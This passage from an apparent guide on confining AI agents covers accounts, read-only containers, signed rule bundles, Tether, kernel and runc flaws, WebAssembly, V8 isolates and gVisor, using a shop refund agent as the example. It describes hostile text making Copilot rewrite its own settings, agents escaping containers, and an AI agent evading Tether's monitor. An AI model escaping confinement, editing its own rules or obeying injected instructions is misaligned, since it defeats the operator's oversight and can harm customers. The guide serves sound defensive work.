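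An assessor can find this mistake by listing the running processes and the account each one uses. No two layers should share an account, and none should run as root without a good reason. The assessor should also check whether the agent's account can run commands as an administrator or belongs to a group with access to the other layers' files. Finally, the assessor should use the agent's account to try to read a dummy credential, and the attempt should fail.

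Without administrator rights, Sandlock cannot switch accounts, so the confined command runs under the developer's own account and only Landlock and seccomp restrict it. The assessor then has to confirm that both are active. Sandlock will not start if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, which arrived with Linux 6.12. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best coding agent sandbox that supports kernel-level process isolation?*, OpenShell operators can choose whether Landlock fails in that case or applies whatever restrictions the kernel supports. With the second setting, the kernel may enforce only part of a policy that looks strict.

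Separate accounts also don't help if the agent can write to the file that holds its rules. Coding agents are especially exposed because their settings are often in the same project folder as the code they edit. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, let hostile text make the agent change its own settings and run commands without the developer's approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

To notice this failure, an assessor first has to find out which file the decision point reads, since there may be several copies. The assessor then has to check who can write to that file and to the folders above it. A process that can write to a folder can usually replace a file in it, even if the file is read-only. Comparing the rules with a reviewed copy on another machine shows whether they have already been changed.

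An attacker who takes over the shared kernel through a serious flaw can bypass accounts and permissions, even if they are configured correctly. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines. Seccomp reduces the risk by blocking the agent's access to some kernel code, but it must still allow the system calls the agent needs.

An assessor can compare the running kernel with the supplier's security notices to find known flaws, but inspecting the settings will not reveal unknown ones. Checking the version on disk can mislead, because a machine that has installed an update usually keeps running the old kernel until it restarts. The assessor can also read the seccomp filter to see how much of the kernel remains exposed.

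Signs of a successful attack have to come from outside the machine, because an attacker who controls the kernel can alter local logs. In Wei's survey, 40% of projects kept no security log, and only 5% kept one designed to reveal tampering. The shop can send each approval to a second machine as it happens and compare that list daily with the payment provider's records. A refund with no matching approval means someone has bypassed the gateway.

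## Putting the layers in read-only containers

Separate accounts keep the agent away from the payment credential, but its code can still read system files and list the other processes on the machine. A container hides most of these. If the container's files are also read-only, code inside it cannot make a lasting change to the gateway's program or the $50 rule. The main weakness is still the shared kernel.

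### What a container adds to a process

A tool such as Docker starts a container as an ordinary process with four additions.

- Namespaces limit what the process can see. One covers process numbers, another covers network connections and a third covers the folder tree, so an agent with its own namespaces sees only its own. A user namespace covers accounts. It lets a program be root inside the container while the host treats it as an account with no special rights.
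- Control groups limit memory, processor time and the number of processes. If code that the agent wrote runs in an endless loop, the gateway still gets its share of the processor.
- Reduced privileges take away most of root's powers. Linux divides these into about 40 capabilities, such as setting the clock, and container tools withhold the ones that most programs don't need. They usually add a seccomp filter too.
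- A separate file system replaces the host's folders with the contents of an image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run.

An image is a stack of layers. The gateway's image might have a basic Linux system at the bottom, a language runtime above it and the gateway program on top. An overlay file system presents the stack as a single folder tree and adds an empty writable layer. When a program changes a file, the kernel copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. Several containers can therefore share the layers of one image while their changes stay separate.

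### Read-only files, mounts and images

Containers have a writable layer by default, according to Tenable's *5.13 Ensure that the container's root filesystem is mounted as read only*, a check from a widely used Docker security benchmark. This layer survives restarts and lasts until someone deletes the container. An attacker who takes over the gateway could use it to replace the gateway's program with one that approves everything. Operators can switch off the layer with one option, and every write to the root file system then fails.

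Official hardening advice recommends read-only containers. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, published SP 800-190, a container security guide. According to The Art of Service's *SP800-190-3.15*, a third-party restatement of the guide, operators should make the root file system read-only wherever the application supports it. Paths that must stay writable go in a volume, storage from outside the container, or in tmpfs, a folder that exists only in memory. According to a US defence rule for one commercial Kubernetes product, which STIG Viewer (2024) reproduces, the setting also forces a container's makers to decide explicitly which data should persist.

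The agent needs somewhere to save its scripts in the execution layer, either a tmpfs folder or a volume. A tmpfs folder disappears when the container stops, along with anything an attacker put there. A volume keeps its contents, so the next container that mounts it may run the attacker's files.

The shop can also mount its rules in a container as a read-only volume, which stops only that container from writing to them. The host can still change the files, and so can any other container that has the same volume mounted as writable. In Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines, a read-only mount does not cover other mounts beneath it, as *KEP-3857* explains. If the shop mounts its rules folder read-only and a separate disk with the list of trusted customers is mounted in a subfolder, the container can still write to that list.

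Kubernetes 1.30 introduced a recursive setting, as an alpha feature, that also covers the subfolders (Kubernetes, 2024). It requires Linux 5.12 or later and is off by default. With the value "Enabled", a container won't start on a machine that lacks support. With "IfPossible", it starts anyway and the subfolders stay writable. An assessor should read the status that Kubernetes reports for each mount, because the configuration file shows only what the operator requested.

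Neither setting detects a change to the stored image on the host's disk. Container tools compare an image with its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, when they download it, but they don't normally repeat the check each time a program reads a file. The Linux feature dm-verity does, using a stored hash for each block of the disk, usually 4 kilobytes in size. It groups these hashes into blocks and hashes those, and so on until a single root hash remains.

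An image of 1 gigabyte has 262,144 such blocks. With 128 hashes to a block, the first level of hashes fills 2,048 blocks, the second fills 16 and the third fits in one. To verify any block of the image, the kernel computes at most four hashes and compares the last with the root hash. If a single bit has changed, the comparison fails and the program gets an error instead of the data. This protection works only if the root hash comes from a place where the attacker cannot write.

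### The refund rules as a signed bundle

Suppose the shop keeps its rules outside the image, so that it can change the limit without rebuilding the decision point.

1. A manager edits the limit and a colleague approves the change. A build server packs the rules into one file, called a bundle, with a hash of each rule file. It signs the list of hashes with a private key that never leaves the server.
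2. The shop copies the bundle to the production machine and mounts it read-only in the policy container. The public key for checking the signature is part of the container's image, which is also read-only.
3. When the decision point starts, it verifies the signature and the hashes and loads the rules into memory. If a check fails, it does not start, and the gateway blocks all refunds.
4. The record of past refunds changes with every payment, so it cannot be in the bundle. It stays in a writable database with its own access controls.

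Open Policy Agent can load and verify signed bundles of this kind. The public key must not be in the same writable folder as the bundle, because anyone who could replace the bundle could also replace the key.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Code in the policy container edits the rules or the decision point's program | Fails, because both are read-only |
| Someone with access to the host's disk substitutes a forged bundle | Fails at the next start, when the decision point checks the signature |
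| An attacker uses a bug in the decision point to change the limit in its memory | Succeeds until the next restart |
| An attacker with a manager's login sends new rules through the administration interface | Succeeds, because the system treats the change as legitimate |
| An attacker saves a program in a writable volume that the operator forgot to remove | Succeeds, and the program is still there after a restart |

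The bundle therefore stops lasting changes by anyone who has neither the signing key nor a manager's login. An old bundle with a higher limit would still pass the check, though, because its signature is still valid. Regular restarts limit how long a change in memory can last, but an attacker who knows the bug can make the change again. For the administration interface, the shop can require a second person's approval before the server signs anything and turn off any function that lets the decision point accept unsigned rules while running.

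### Parma: binding containers to an attested policy

The shop's design also requires trusting the host, because the host's administrator can remount the rules as writable or replace the image together with the public key inside it. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to run containers on a host that the customer does not trust. A group of containers runs in its own virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory so that the host cannot read it.

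The host still has to start the containers, which it does by sending commands to a small program inside the virtual machine. Encryption alone would not stop the host from starting a malicious container next to the real ones. Parma therefore gives this program an execution policy, which the customer writes in advance. The policy covers 17 kinds of action, including mounting a layer, starting a process and reading logs. For the shop's decision point, the policy would work as follows.

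1. The shop lists the dm-verity root hash of every layer in the image, the order of the layers, the start command and the environment settings.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor includes a hash of this policy in its attestation report, a signed statement of what software is running. Nobody can change that entry afterwards.
3. When the host sends a command to mount a layer, the program inside compares the layer's root hash with the list and refuses if it is missing.
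4. A separate key service releases the key to the refund database only if the report contains the expected policy hash.

An attestation report describes the virtual machine at start-up, so without the policy a host could behave properly until the key arrived and then load a malicious container. Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that the policy prevents this. The starting state is safe, and each action the policy allows keeps it safe, so every later state is safe too. Their argument is in prose and has no machine-checked proof, and it depends on what the customer allows. For example, the host can open a command line in the container if the shop's policy permits it.

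Most of the slowdown comes from the encrypted virtual machine. In tests on an AMD server processor, the virtual machine slowed a standard set of computing tasks by 13% on average and a server for AI models by 26%. The execution policy added about 1% or less. One task in the standard set slowed by 38%, more than the 26% upper limit given in the paper's summary.

By 2023, Microsoft had published the code for Parma and was using it as the basis for confidential containers on Azure Container Instances, its service for running containers without managing servers. Parma is a safebox, so it would stop a cloud operator from installing a decision point with a $50,000 limit, but it would not stop an agent from requesting refunds under the real limit. Johnson and colleagues also exclude side channels.

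### Tether: checking changes before they take effect

An agent that repairs code or edits documents has to change files, so its execution layer can't be entirely read-only. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a temporary overlay, which leaves the real files untouched, and records the command's system calls. It uses these calls to work out what the command did in terms of 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action the command took, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it deletes the overlay.

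Tether also tracks where data came from. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but may not send out the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the commands are identical, because copying in the inventory made the report sensitive.

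A temporary layer can't hold network requests, so Tether holds each one in a proxy, checks everything the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops the request. If a later step breaks the rules, Tether can still discard the command's file changes, but it can't recall a request it has already forwarded. For the shop, a refund request therefore needs its own check before Tether forwards it.

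Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two collections of software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 sessions that contained an attack and wrongly blocked 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. For comparison, they tested the mode of Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When they gave the model Tether's policy to apply, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless sessions (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

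The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. It excludes programs that keep running in the background, database queries, and harmful edits to files that the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the sessions in one collection and 22% in the other call for a judgment about content that no such monitor can make. They also refined the policy by testing it on sessions from the same collections, so the results may be better than a new user would get. In a separate test, an AI agent trying to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version.

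The policy language is written in Lean, a proof checker, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never reaches an outside server. The proofs depend on Tether correctly identifying what each command did, and they do not cover the kernel, which supplies the overlay and the record of system calls.

### The shared kernel and the container software

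Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw made public on 29 April 2026, let any program that could read a file temporarily change the kernel's in-memory copy of it. Every other process then saw the altered version. Docker (2026) explains that the changes also reached other containers on the host, including through shared image layers. Read-only settings gave no protection because the attacker never wrote to the file itself. dm-verity would not have detected the change either, since it checks data as it is read from disk.

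The flaw affected almost every Linux system with a kernel from 2017 or later. The kernel's developers fixed it on 1 April, but CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) found no distribution with a corrected package when the details and a working exploit came out. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw and could reach other customers' containers on the same machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency also listed it as exploited.

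Docker restricted containers' access to the affected part of the kernel while users waited for updates. Its first attempt broke networking for many 32-bit programs, and its second, in version 29.4.3, relied on security modules that not every host has switched on. Docker therefore calls the kernel update the real fix. On 27 May, four weeks after the disclosure, Ubuntu users still did not have that update.

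Attackers can also target runc, the program that sets up containers by default for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes (CNCF, 2025). In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) announced three high-severity flaws in runc. Each let an attacker break out of the container completely because runc failed to enforce its limits on writing to the kernel's control files. User namespaces protect against two of the three, as does running the container's programs without root rights. For the third, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root rights.

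An attacker had to supply an image or choose a container's mount settings to use these flaws. The shop's refund agent can do neither, but a coding agent often builds and starts containers. An operator can remove much of this risk by having the coding agent build its containers on a different machine from the gateway and the policy database.

Two more sets of flaws followed in June 2026. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes a minor flaw in runc that let a malicious image delete certain files on the host or create a few harmless links. Docker users were safe because Docker places a read-only layer over the image before runc starts.

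Karp (2026) announced patch releases for containerd, which downloads images and manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes, and reported five flaws in it. Three were critical. The first let an attacker store a malicious image under a trusted image's name, so that other containers on the machine would run the attacker's code. The second could let an attacker run commands on the host, and the third could give a container access to the host's devices and folders. Google staff using Gemini and Anthropic researchers using Claude each independently found three of the five flaws.

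| Software | Public since | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| runc, three breakout flaws | November 2025 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Linux kernel, Copy Fail | April 2026 | 6.18.22, 6.19.12, 7.0 |
| runc, limited changes to host files | June 2026 | 1.3.6, 1.4.3, 1.5.0-rc.3 |
| containerd, five flaws | June 2026 | 2.1.9, 2.2.5, 2.3.2 |

Linux distributions often patch an older version without changing its main version number, so a machine with a lower number than these may already be patched. An assessor should also check whether the containers use user namespaces. The developers of LXC, another container system, regard containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from such containers as security flaws.

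## Using language-level sandboxes: WebAssembly and V8 isolates

A program in a container can still make system calls, which is how it reaches kernel flaws like Copy Fail. A language-level sandbox removes that route by running code in a format that has no instruction for making a system call. A program called a runtime translates this format into machine code with the necessary checks. The runtime is an ordinary process, so the protection depends mainly on whether it translates and checks correctly.

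WebAssembly and V8 isolates are two common language-level sandboxes. WebAssembly is a compact format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. V8 isolates run JavaScript and can also run WebAssembly. Agent builders rarely use WebAssembly so far (7% of the projects in Wei's survey), although it suits the small tools that an agent writes and runs once.

### How WebAssembly confines a program

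A compiled WebAssembly program is called a module. Suppose the refund agent writes a tool that adds up the prices of damaged items, and the execution layer runs it as a module. Four rules limit what the module can do.

1. **Validation.** The runtime checks the whole module before running any of it. According to WAMR's *Security Feature*, part of the documentation for a small runtime, the checks cover the types of values, the targets of function calls and the sizes of memory areas. The runtime rejects a module that fails.
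2. **Memory.** The module gets one bounded block of memory, filled with zeros at the start. Its addresses are positions within this block, and the runtime stops the module if it uses a position beyond the end.
3. **Jumps and calls.** The module can jump only to places that it declared when it was loaded. If it chooses a function while running, the runtime checks that the function accepts the right types of values. The record of where to continue after each function lies outside the module's memory, so the module cannot overwrite it.
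4. **Imports.** The module reaches the outside only through functions that the surrounding program hands to it, called imports. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of imports for files, clocks, network connections and the like. With WASI, a module can open only the files and folders that it has been given, much like the tickets that Hardy preferred.

WebAssembly's *Security* describes these rules, which are part of the format's design. They hold only if someone trustworthy applies them. Buil and colleagues point out that some small runtimes skip validation and assume it happened earlier, on another machine. Others load machine code compiled in advance. In both cases the shop has to trust whoever prepared the module.

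### Two examples: a bad address and a single import

WebAssembly allocates memory in pages of 65,536 bytes. If the price tool has one page, its valid addresses run from 0 to 65,535. Reading a 4-byte price at address 65,532 succeeds because it uses the last 4 bytes of the page. Reading one at 65,534 would need bytes 65,534 to 65,537, and the last two don't exist. The runtime therefore stops the module with an error called a trap, and the execution layer keeps running.

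Very large addresses fail too. An instruction can add a fixed number to an address, and in 32-bit arithmetic 4,294,967,295 (the largest 32-bit number) plus 4 would wrap round to 3, an address that looks valid. WebAssembly requires the exact sum, 4,294,967,299, which is beyond the end of memory, so the module traps.

Comparing every address with the limit would take time. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, avoids most of these comparisons by leaving the addresses around a module's memory empty, so that the processor reports a stray access. Wasmtime's *Security* describes a further 2 GB of empty addresses in front of the memory. No module should reach them, but they catch some compiler mistakes.

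The limit applies only to the block as a whole, so an overlong item description can still overwrite the total stored next to it. A hostile complaint could therefore change the tool's answer without escaping the sandbox, and the execution layer should treat that answer as untrusted.

Suppose the tool also has to request the refund. The shop gives it one import, a function that takes an order number and an amount. The tool can't open a file or contact a server, because it has no function for either, but it can call that function a thousand times or ask for $5,000. The function must therefore send every request through the gateway, with the customer's identity taken from the login session and not from the tool. If the function paid refunds directly with the shop's credential, the tool could empty the account without escaping the sandbox.

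A more general import, such as a function that sends any text to any address, would let the tool post customers' complaints on a public website. Cloudflare, which runs its customers' code on servers worldwide, tries to design interfaces that can "only express allowed operations and no more", according to its *Security model*. Even printing text can be risky, because some terminals treat certain character sequences as instructions, which can lead them to write files or run commands. Wasmtime makes these sequences harmless before they reach the screen.

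Imports can also contain errors. *CVE-2026-58494 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Wasmtime's WASI functions that let a module overwrite files it had permission only to read. *Wasmtime_jll*, a list of advisories for users of the Julia programming language, includes another 2026 flaw that let a module bypass a ban on writing. If the shop had shared its rules folder with the price tool as read-only, either flaw could have put the $50 limit at risk. The tool doesn't need that folder, so the shop should not share it. The shop should also run Wasmtime under an account that cannot write to the rules, so that the kernel blocks any write that Wasmtime wrongly allows.

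None of this stops a module from using up memory or looping forever, so the host program has to set limits. Some of Wasmtime's limits on WASI resources were off by default before version 42.0.0, according to the *Wasmtime* page on the vulnerability tracker vuln.today.

### V8 isolates

V8 is the JavaScript engine Google develops for Chrome. An isolate is a separate instance of the engine's working memory, or heap, and one process can hold many isolates. A script can access only the objects in its own heap. Cloudflare's Workers service runs customers' scripts in isolates, with tens of thousands of customers sharing one process.

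Cloudflare doesn't give each customer a separate process because it estimates that doing so could easily take ten times as much processor time. Many customers' scripts run for less than a millisecond at a time, and a processor core may switch between thousands of customers every second. Varda, the architect of Workers, says in the talk *Fine-Grained Sandboxing with V8 Isolates* that isolates also start 10 to 100 times faster than containers or virtual machines. An agent that runs many short scripts would benefit too.

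The drawback is that isolation depends on a large and complicated compiler. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while the script runs and produces specialised versions of code that runs often. If a function has received only whole numbers so far, V8 can produce a version for whole numbers with fewer checks. If the compiler omits a necessary check, a script may be able to read or write memory it should not reach.

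In September and November 2025, Google fixed two such errors in V8, CVE-2025-10585 and CVE-2025-13223, that attackers were already exploiting. Both were type confusions, in which the engine treats one kind of object as another, and both could corrupt the heap. In Chrome, an attacker who takes over V8 is still confined to a restricted process. When a server runs many customers' isolates in one process, restricting that process does not separate the attacker from other customers' data.

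Cloudflare acknowledges that V8 has a larger attack surface than a virtual machine. Google pays large bounties for reported flaws in V8 and tests the engine continuously. But V8 is open source, so attackers can also learn about flaws from the published patches. Cloudflare has automated most of its release process and installs V8 patches in less than 24 hours. When Cloudflare made the comparison, Chrome had cut the same delay from 33 days to 15.

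### The layers that Cloudflare adds

Cloudflare supplements V8's isolation with separate processes. It runs several copies of the runtime on each machine and assigns customers to them by how much it trusts them, so a free account never shares a process with a large corporate customer.

Cloudflare also blocks each runtime process from accessing files and the network, using the namespaces and seccomp filters that containers use. It can apply them more strictly than container software usually can, because a container has to read its program from disk after the restrictions begin. The Workers runtime has already loaded by then, and it receives customers' scripts later through a local socket. The process therefore has an empty file system, and seccomp blocks every system call that deals with files.

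A separate supervisor process fetches the scripts. The runtime can obtain a script only if it has received the key to that script with an incoming request, so an attacker who controls the runtime cannot list or download other customers' code. Outgoing web requests pass through a proxy that blocks Cloudflare's internal services and labels each request with the script that sent it. The shop could run agent-written code the same way, with the proxy allowing requests only to the gateway.

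In 2025 Cloudflare also strengthened the boundaries inside the process. *Safe in the sandbox*, by Corry and Gupta, describes two measures. The first is the V8 sandbox, in which objects in a heap refer to one another by 32-bit offsets from a fixed base address instead of by full addresses. A 32-bit offset can reach only 4 GiB, so even a corrupted reference points into the same region, which Cloudflare gives to a single isolate.

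The second measure uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access from code with a different label. About 12 labels are available. If Cloudflare assigns them at random, a stray access to another isolate has a 92% chance of being blocked. Assigning them in strict rotation blocks every stray access from a corrupted array, a common kind of error. Each area takes up 8 GiB, so with 12 labels the same one recurs only after 96 GiB, and a corrupted array can reach at most 32 GiB beyond its own area. Corry and Gupta assume that the attacker can corrupt data but cannot run their own machine code, which could switch the labels off.

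### Spectre between isolates

Spectre is a class of side-channel attacks that work even if V8 has no bugs. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts executing that path before it can check the guess. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched may remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later operations, a program can infer something about that data, even if it was not allowed to read it. Kernels have defences against such attacks between processes, but these do little to protect isolates that share a process.

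Cloudflare tries to make such attacks too slow to be useful. Inside a Worker, the clock does not advance while code is running, and a script cannot start a second thread to measure time. The runtime moves scripts with suspicious performance figures into their own processes, a defence that Cloudflare's paper *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) introduced. Cloudflare also rearranges memory from time to time, which makes an attacker start again.

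In research from 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen mounted a Spectre attack on Cloudflare's live service, using one Worker to read a secret from another at up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy (*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*). They owned both Workers and had planted the secret themselves. Cloudflare's security documentation, which reports that the company could not make a remote attack work against its live service even with help from leading Spectre experts, is therefore out of date.

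An earlier attack leaked 120 bits per hour, a rate at which reading a 256-bit key takes more than two hours. At 12 bits per second, it takes about 21 seconds once the attacker has located the key. Cloudflare's detector had a gap because it moved a suspicious script only after the script's current run ended, and some runs last for hours. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* notes that the researchers needed neither a V8 flaw nor a conventional sandbox escape.

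Cloudflare has since changed the detector to handle long runs, and the V8 sandbox and memory protection keys block the researchers' method. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in the previous three years. Schwarzl and Pedersen still describe both measures as incomplete, because other variants of Spectre may get past them.

Wasmtime has only a few basic defences of this kind. In 2018, the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, concluded that the best defence was to keep different websites' data in different processes. Processes and virtual machines can use kernel and hypervisor defences against Spectre, although, as Cloudflare notes, they have no complete defence either. For the shop, the practical rule is to keep the payment credential out of any process that runs agent-written code.

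### Sandboxing the agent's tools or the policy engine

Builders use WebAssembly in two places in an agent system, and it protects something different in each.

In the execution layer, the module holds code that the agent wrote, and the sandbox protects the runtime, the other modules and the machine from it. The sandbox suits tools that calculate, convert or filter data. A coding agent that needs a command line, a package manager and a compiler is hard to run in one, because these programs depend on a whole operating system.

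In the API layer, the module can hold the rules. Open Policy Agent can compile rules into a WebAssembly module, and Cedar, the rule language that AWS uses for its agent policies, also has a WebAssembly build. The shop's gateway could load such a module, pass it the order number, the amount and the earlier refunds, and get back allow or deny without a network call to a separate service. The module needs no access to files or the network, so a faulty rule, or one supplied by an outside firm, could not read the gateway's keys or send customers' data anywhere.

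But the sandbox does not protect the rules from the gateway. The gateway can read and change all of the module's memory, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can replace the $50 limit or ignore the module's answer. In Buil and colleagues' terms, WebAssembly is a sandbox and not a safebox. Loading the rules into the agent's own process would be worse, for the same reason as with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

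The shop also should not run both kinds of module in one process, because agent-written code that escaped its module could then reach the rules directly.

### The "bulletproof isolation" claim

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for agents in finance. A language-model system called Aristotle translates a company's written policy into Lean, the proof checker that Tether also uses. The protocol turns each request by the agent into a mathematical statement. For the shop's first refund, the statement would be that $35 plus earlier refunds of $0 is at most $50. The gateway passes the request on if Lean can prove the statement and blocks it otherwise. Both Lean and the agent's tools run in WebAssembly, which Rashie credits with "bulletproof isolation".

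Containers share the host's kernel, as Rashie says, and so does the process that runs WebAssembly. Code that escapes its module is still subject to the kernel and to any restrictions the builder has placed on that process.

Rashie also claims more for WebAssembly than the format's own documentation does. The paper describes hijacking a program's flow of control as mathematically impossible in WebAssembly. WebAssembly's *Security* states that an attacker can still hijack control flow within a module, by redirecting some calls to other functions that the module declared. It also lists timing attacks and race conditions among the remaining problems. Rashie cites a blog post comparing ways to run untrusted code as support for most of the sandbox's properties. The paper reports no test of the sandbox, and its roadmap adds WebAssembly only in the second of three phases.

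The more serious gap is that the sandbox cannot stop a harmful action that has been approved. Rashie identifies the translation from English into Lean as the protocol's main weakness, but argues that even if an attacker corrupts it, the resulting code stays "permanently trapped" in the sandbox. Suppose the corrupted translation turns the $50 limit into $5,000. Lean then correctly proves that a $4,000 refund is within the limit, the gateway passes the request on, and the payment provider sends the money, even though no code has escaped the sandbox.

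### Flaws in runtimes and compilers

Wasmtime's sandbox has itself failed in the past, but its 2025 record looked reassuring. Crichton (2025), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*, rated the most serious flaw in the November release as low severity.

In April 2026 the project published 12 advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that the developers found 11 of the 12 flaws by searching the code with language models for three weeks. Two were critical and could let a module escape the sandbox. Six of the 11 were in Wasmtime's two compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch.

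The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported two further critical flaws in October, both in Cranelift, and OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) lists another from 4 December.

| Published in 2026 | Part affected | Type of flaw and effect | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Winch | Wrong memory access, possible escape | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
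| April | Cranelift on 64-bit Arm processors | Wrong memory access, possible escape | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| October | Cranelift on 64-bit Arm processors | Wrong jump target, possible escape | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
| October | Cranelift on all processors | Type confusion, possible escape | 36.0.19, 43.0.0 |
| December | Cranelift | Wrong jump distance, rated critical | 51.0.1 |

The April flaws mattered less in practice than their ratings suggest, because Winch is not the default compiler and the Cranelift flaw required unusual settings. The October flaws were in the default compiler, and the Arm one dates back to 2020, according to vuln.today. The rise in reported flaws in 2026 therefore probably reflects better searching more than worse code, but operators who ran hostile modules on Arm during those six years were still exposed.

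The shop's exposure depends on who writes its modules. According to vuln.today, the October flaw that affected all processors did not expose systems that ran only their owners' modules. A gateway that loads only the shop's own compiled rules is such a system, but an execution layer that compiles whatever the agent writes is not, because a customer's message may influence the code.

### Verified compilers

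Since so many of these flaws are in compilers, one solution is to prove the compiler correct. Researchers have done this for an important part of Cranelift, its rules for choosing machine instructions. The proofs show that each rule they cover preserves the meaning of the code it translates.

The critical Cranelift flaw of April was in these rules. The proofs missed it because they described an older version of Cranelift, and the flaw first appeared in version 32.0.0. The verification tool flagged the flaw when the developers updated the mathematical model, so verifying every change would have caught it. The Bytecode Alliance, the industry group behind Wasmtime, is now working to add the checks to its normal development process.

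But proofs about these rules do not cover the rest of the compiler. Judging by their descriptions, the October flaws were outside these rules, in the compiler's internal numbering and in how it lays out large branches.

Another approach is to prove a narrower property of a whole compiler. In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces stays inside the sandbox, whatever module it receives. The proof does not have to show that the code computes the right answer. This is sensible for the shop, because a wrong total from the price tool still has to pass the gateway, whereas code that escapes the sandbox can bypass it. vWasm's output is slower than Cranelift's because vWasm does much less optimisation. The same researchers built a second compiler that translates modules into Rust, a language whose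 compiler rejects most unsafe memory access. Its output ran at speeds comparable to those of ordinary runtimes, but the shop would then have to trust the Rust compiler.

Neither kind of proof covers the imports, so the WASI flaws that let modules write to protected files would have remained. The proofs cover Spectre only if the researchers model timing, and they do not check which imports the shop chooses.

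### Above or below containers

People who rank WebAssembly above containers usually compare interfaces. A container can make most of Linux's system calls, while the price tool has one function that takes two numbers. A module without imports could not have exploited Copy Fail, because it cannot make system calls. By this measure, WebAssembly is stronger as long as the runtime works correctly and the imports stay narrow.

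Some people rank language-level sandboxes below containers because of what happens when the runtime fails. The processor keeps containers' memories apart, whereas WebAssembly modules and V8 isolates that share a process depend on a compiler to produce the right checks. If the compiler has a bug, an attacker may immediately be able to read everything else in that process, and a Spectre attack doesn't even need a bug. The critical flaws of 2026 support this view, at least for code that an attacker can influence.

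The two rankings assume different arrangements. If each runtime has its own process or container, with access to few system calls and no credentials, an attacker has to get past the compiler's checks and then the kernel's restrictions. This is stronger than a container with the same restrictions but no WebAssembly. A runtime that shares a process with the gateway or the payment credential isolates hostile code less well than an ordinary container does.

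To find out which arrangement a system has, an assessor should first list each module's imports, which standard WebAssembly tools can print, and read the code behind each import. The assessor should then check which runtime version and compiler the system uses, since a fix for Wasmtime takes effect only after the operator has rebuilt and restarted every program that contains Wasmtime. The operator must also recompile any modules that the old version compiled in advance. Finally, the assessor should check what else is in the runtime's process and whether the agent can supply a module without anyone else's approval.

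## Giving the execution layer its own kernel

A container suits a coding agent better than WebAssembly does, but it exposes the host's kernel to the agent's code. The alternative is to give the code a separate kernel. Google's gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. AWS's Firecracker starts small virtual machines, called microVMs, each with its own Linux kernel.

### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

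Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes gVisor as a reimplementation of Linux's system-call interface that needs no elevated privileges. If the refund agent writes a Python script to calculate a partial refund and the script opens a file, gVisor handles the resulting system call.

1. The script makes the usual Linux system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel acts on it.
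3. gVisor's own code finds the file and checks the permissions, using its own records of the sandbox's files and processes.
4. If gVisor needs something from the host, such as data from the disk, it makes a system call itself. It uses far fewer kinds of call than Linux offers, and a seccomp filter blocks the others.

Sandlock also intercepts some system calls, but the host kernel still carries out most of the confined program's calls. With gVisor, an attacker usually needs two flaws, one in gVisor and one in the part of the host kernel that gVisor uses. Google wrote gVisor in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C programs such as Linux. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't run at all because gVisor lacks a call they need.

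Google staff recommend gVisor for an agent much like the shop's. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) imagine a customer with a $149 order who tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run a script that prints the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. Their system runs each script in a new gVisor container with no network, none of root's capabilities, 64 MB of memory and a tenth of a processor. The script would print only the container's own variables and could not send them anywhere itself. Its output goes back to the agent, though, so the container must not hold any secrets.

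The script that tries to read the system's password file would get the container's own copy, which is harmless, although the post credits gVisor with blocking the attempt. The code's five-second time limit stops the Docker command that launched the container, but not necessarily the container itself, so an endless loop may keep running within the container's small resource allowance.

Saboo and Dong also put a gateway outside the sandbox to enforce the refund limit. In their demonstration, the gateway looks for the text "149.00" in the database command, so it works for only one order. The sandbox is closer to something a shop could use.

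### Firecracker: a small virtual machine

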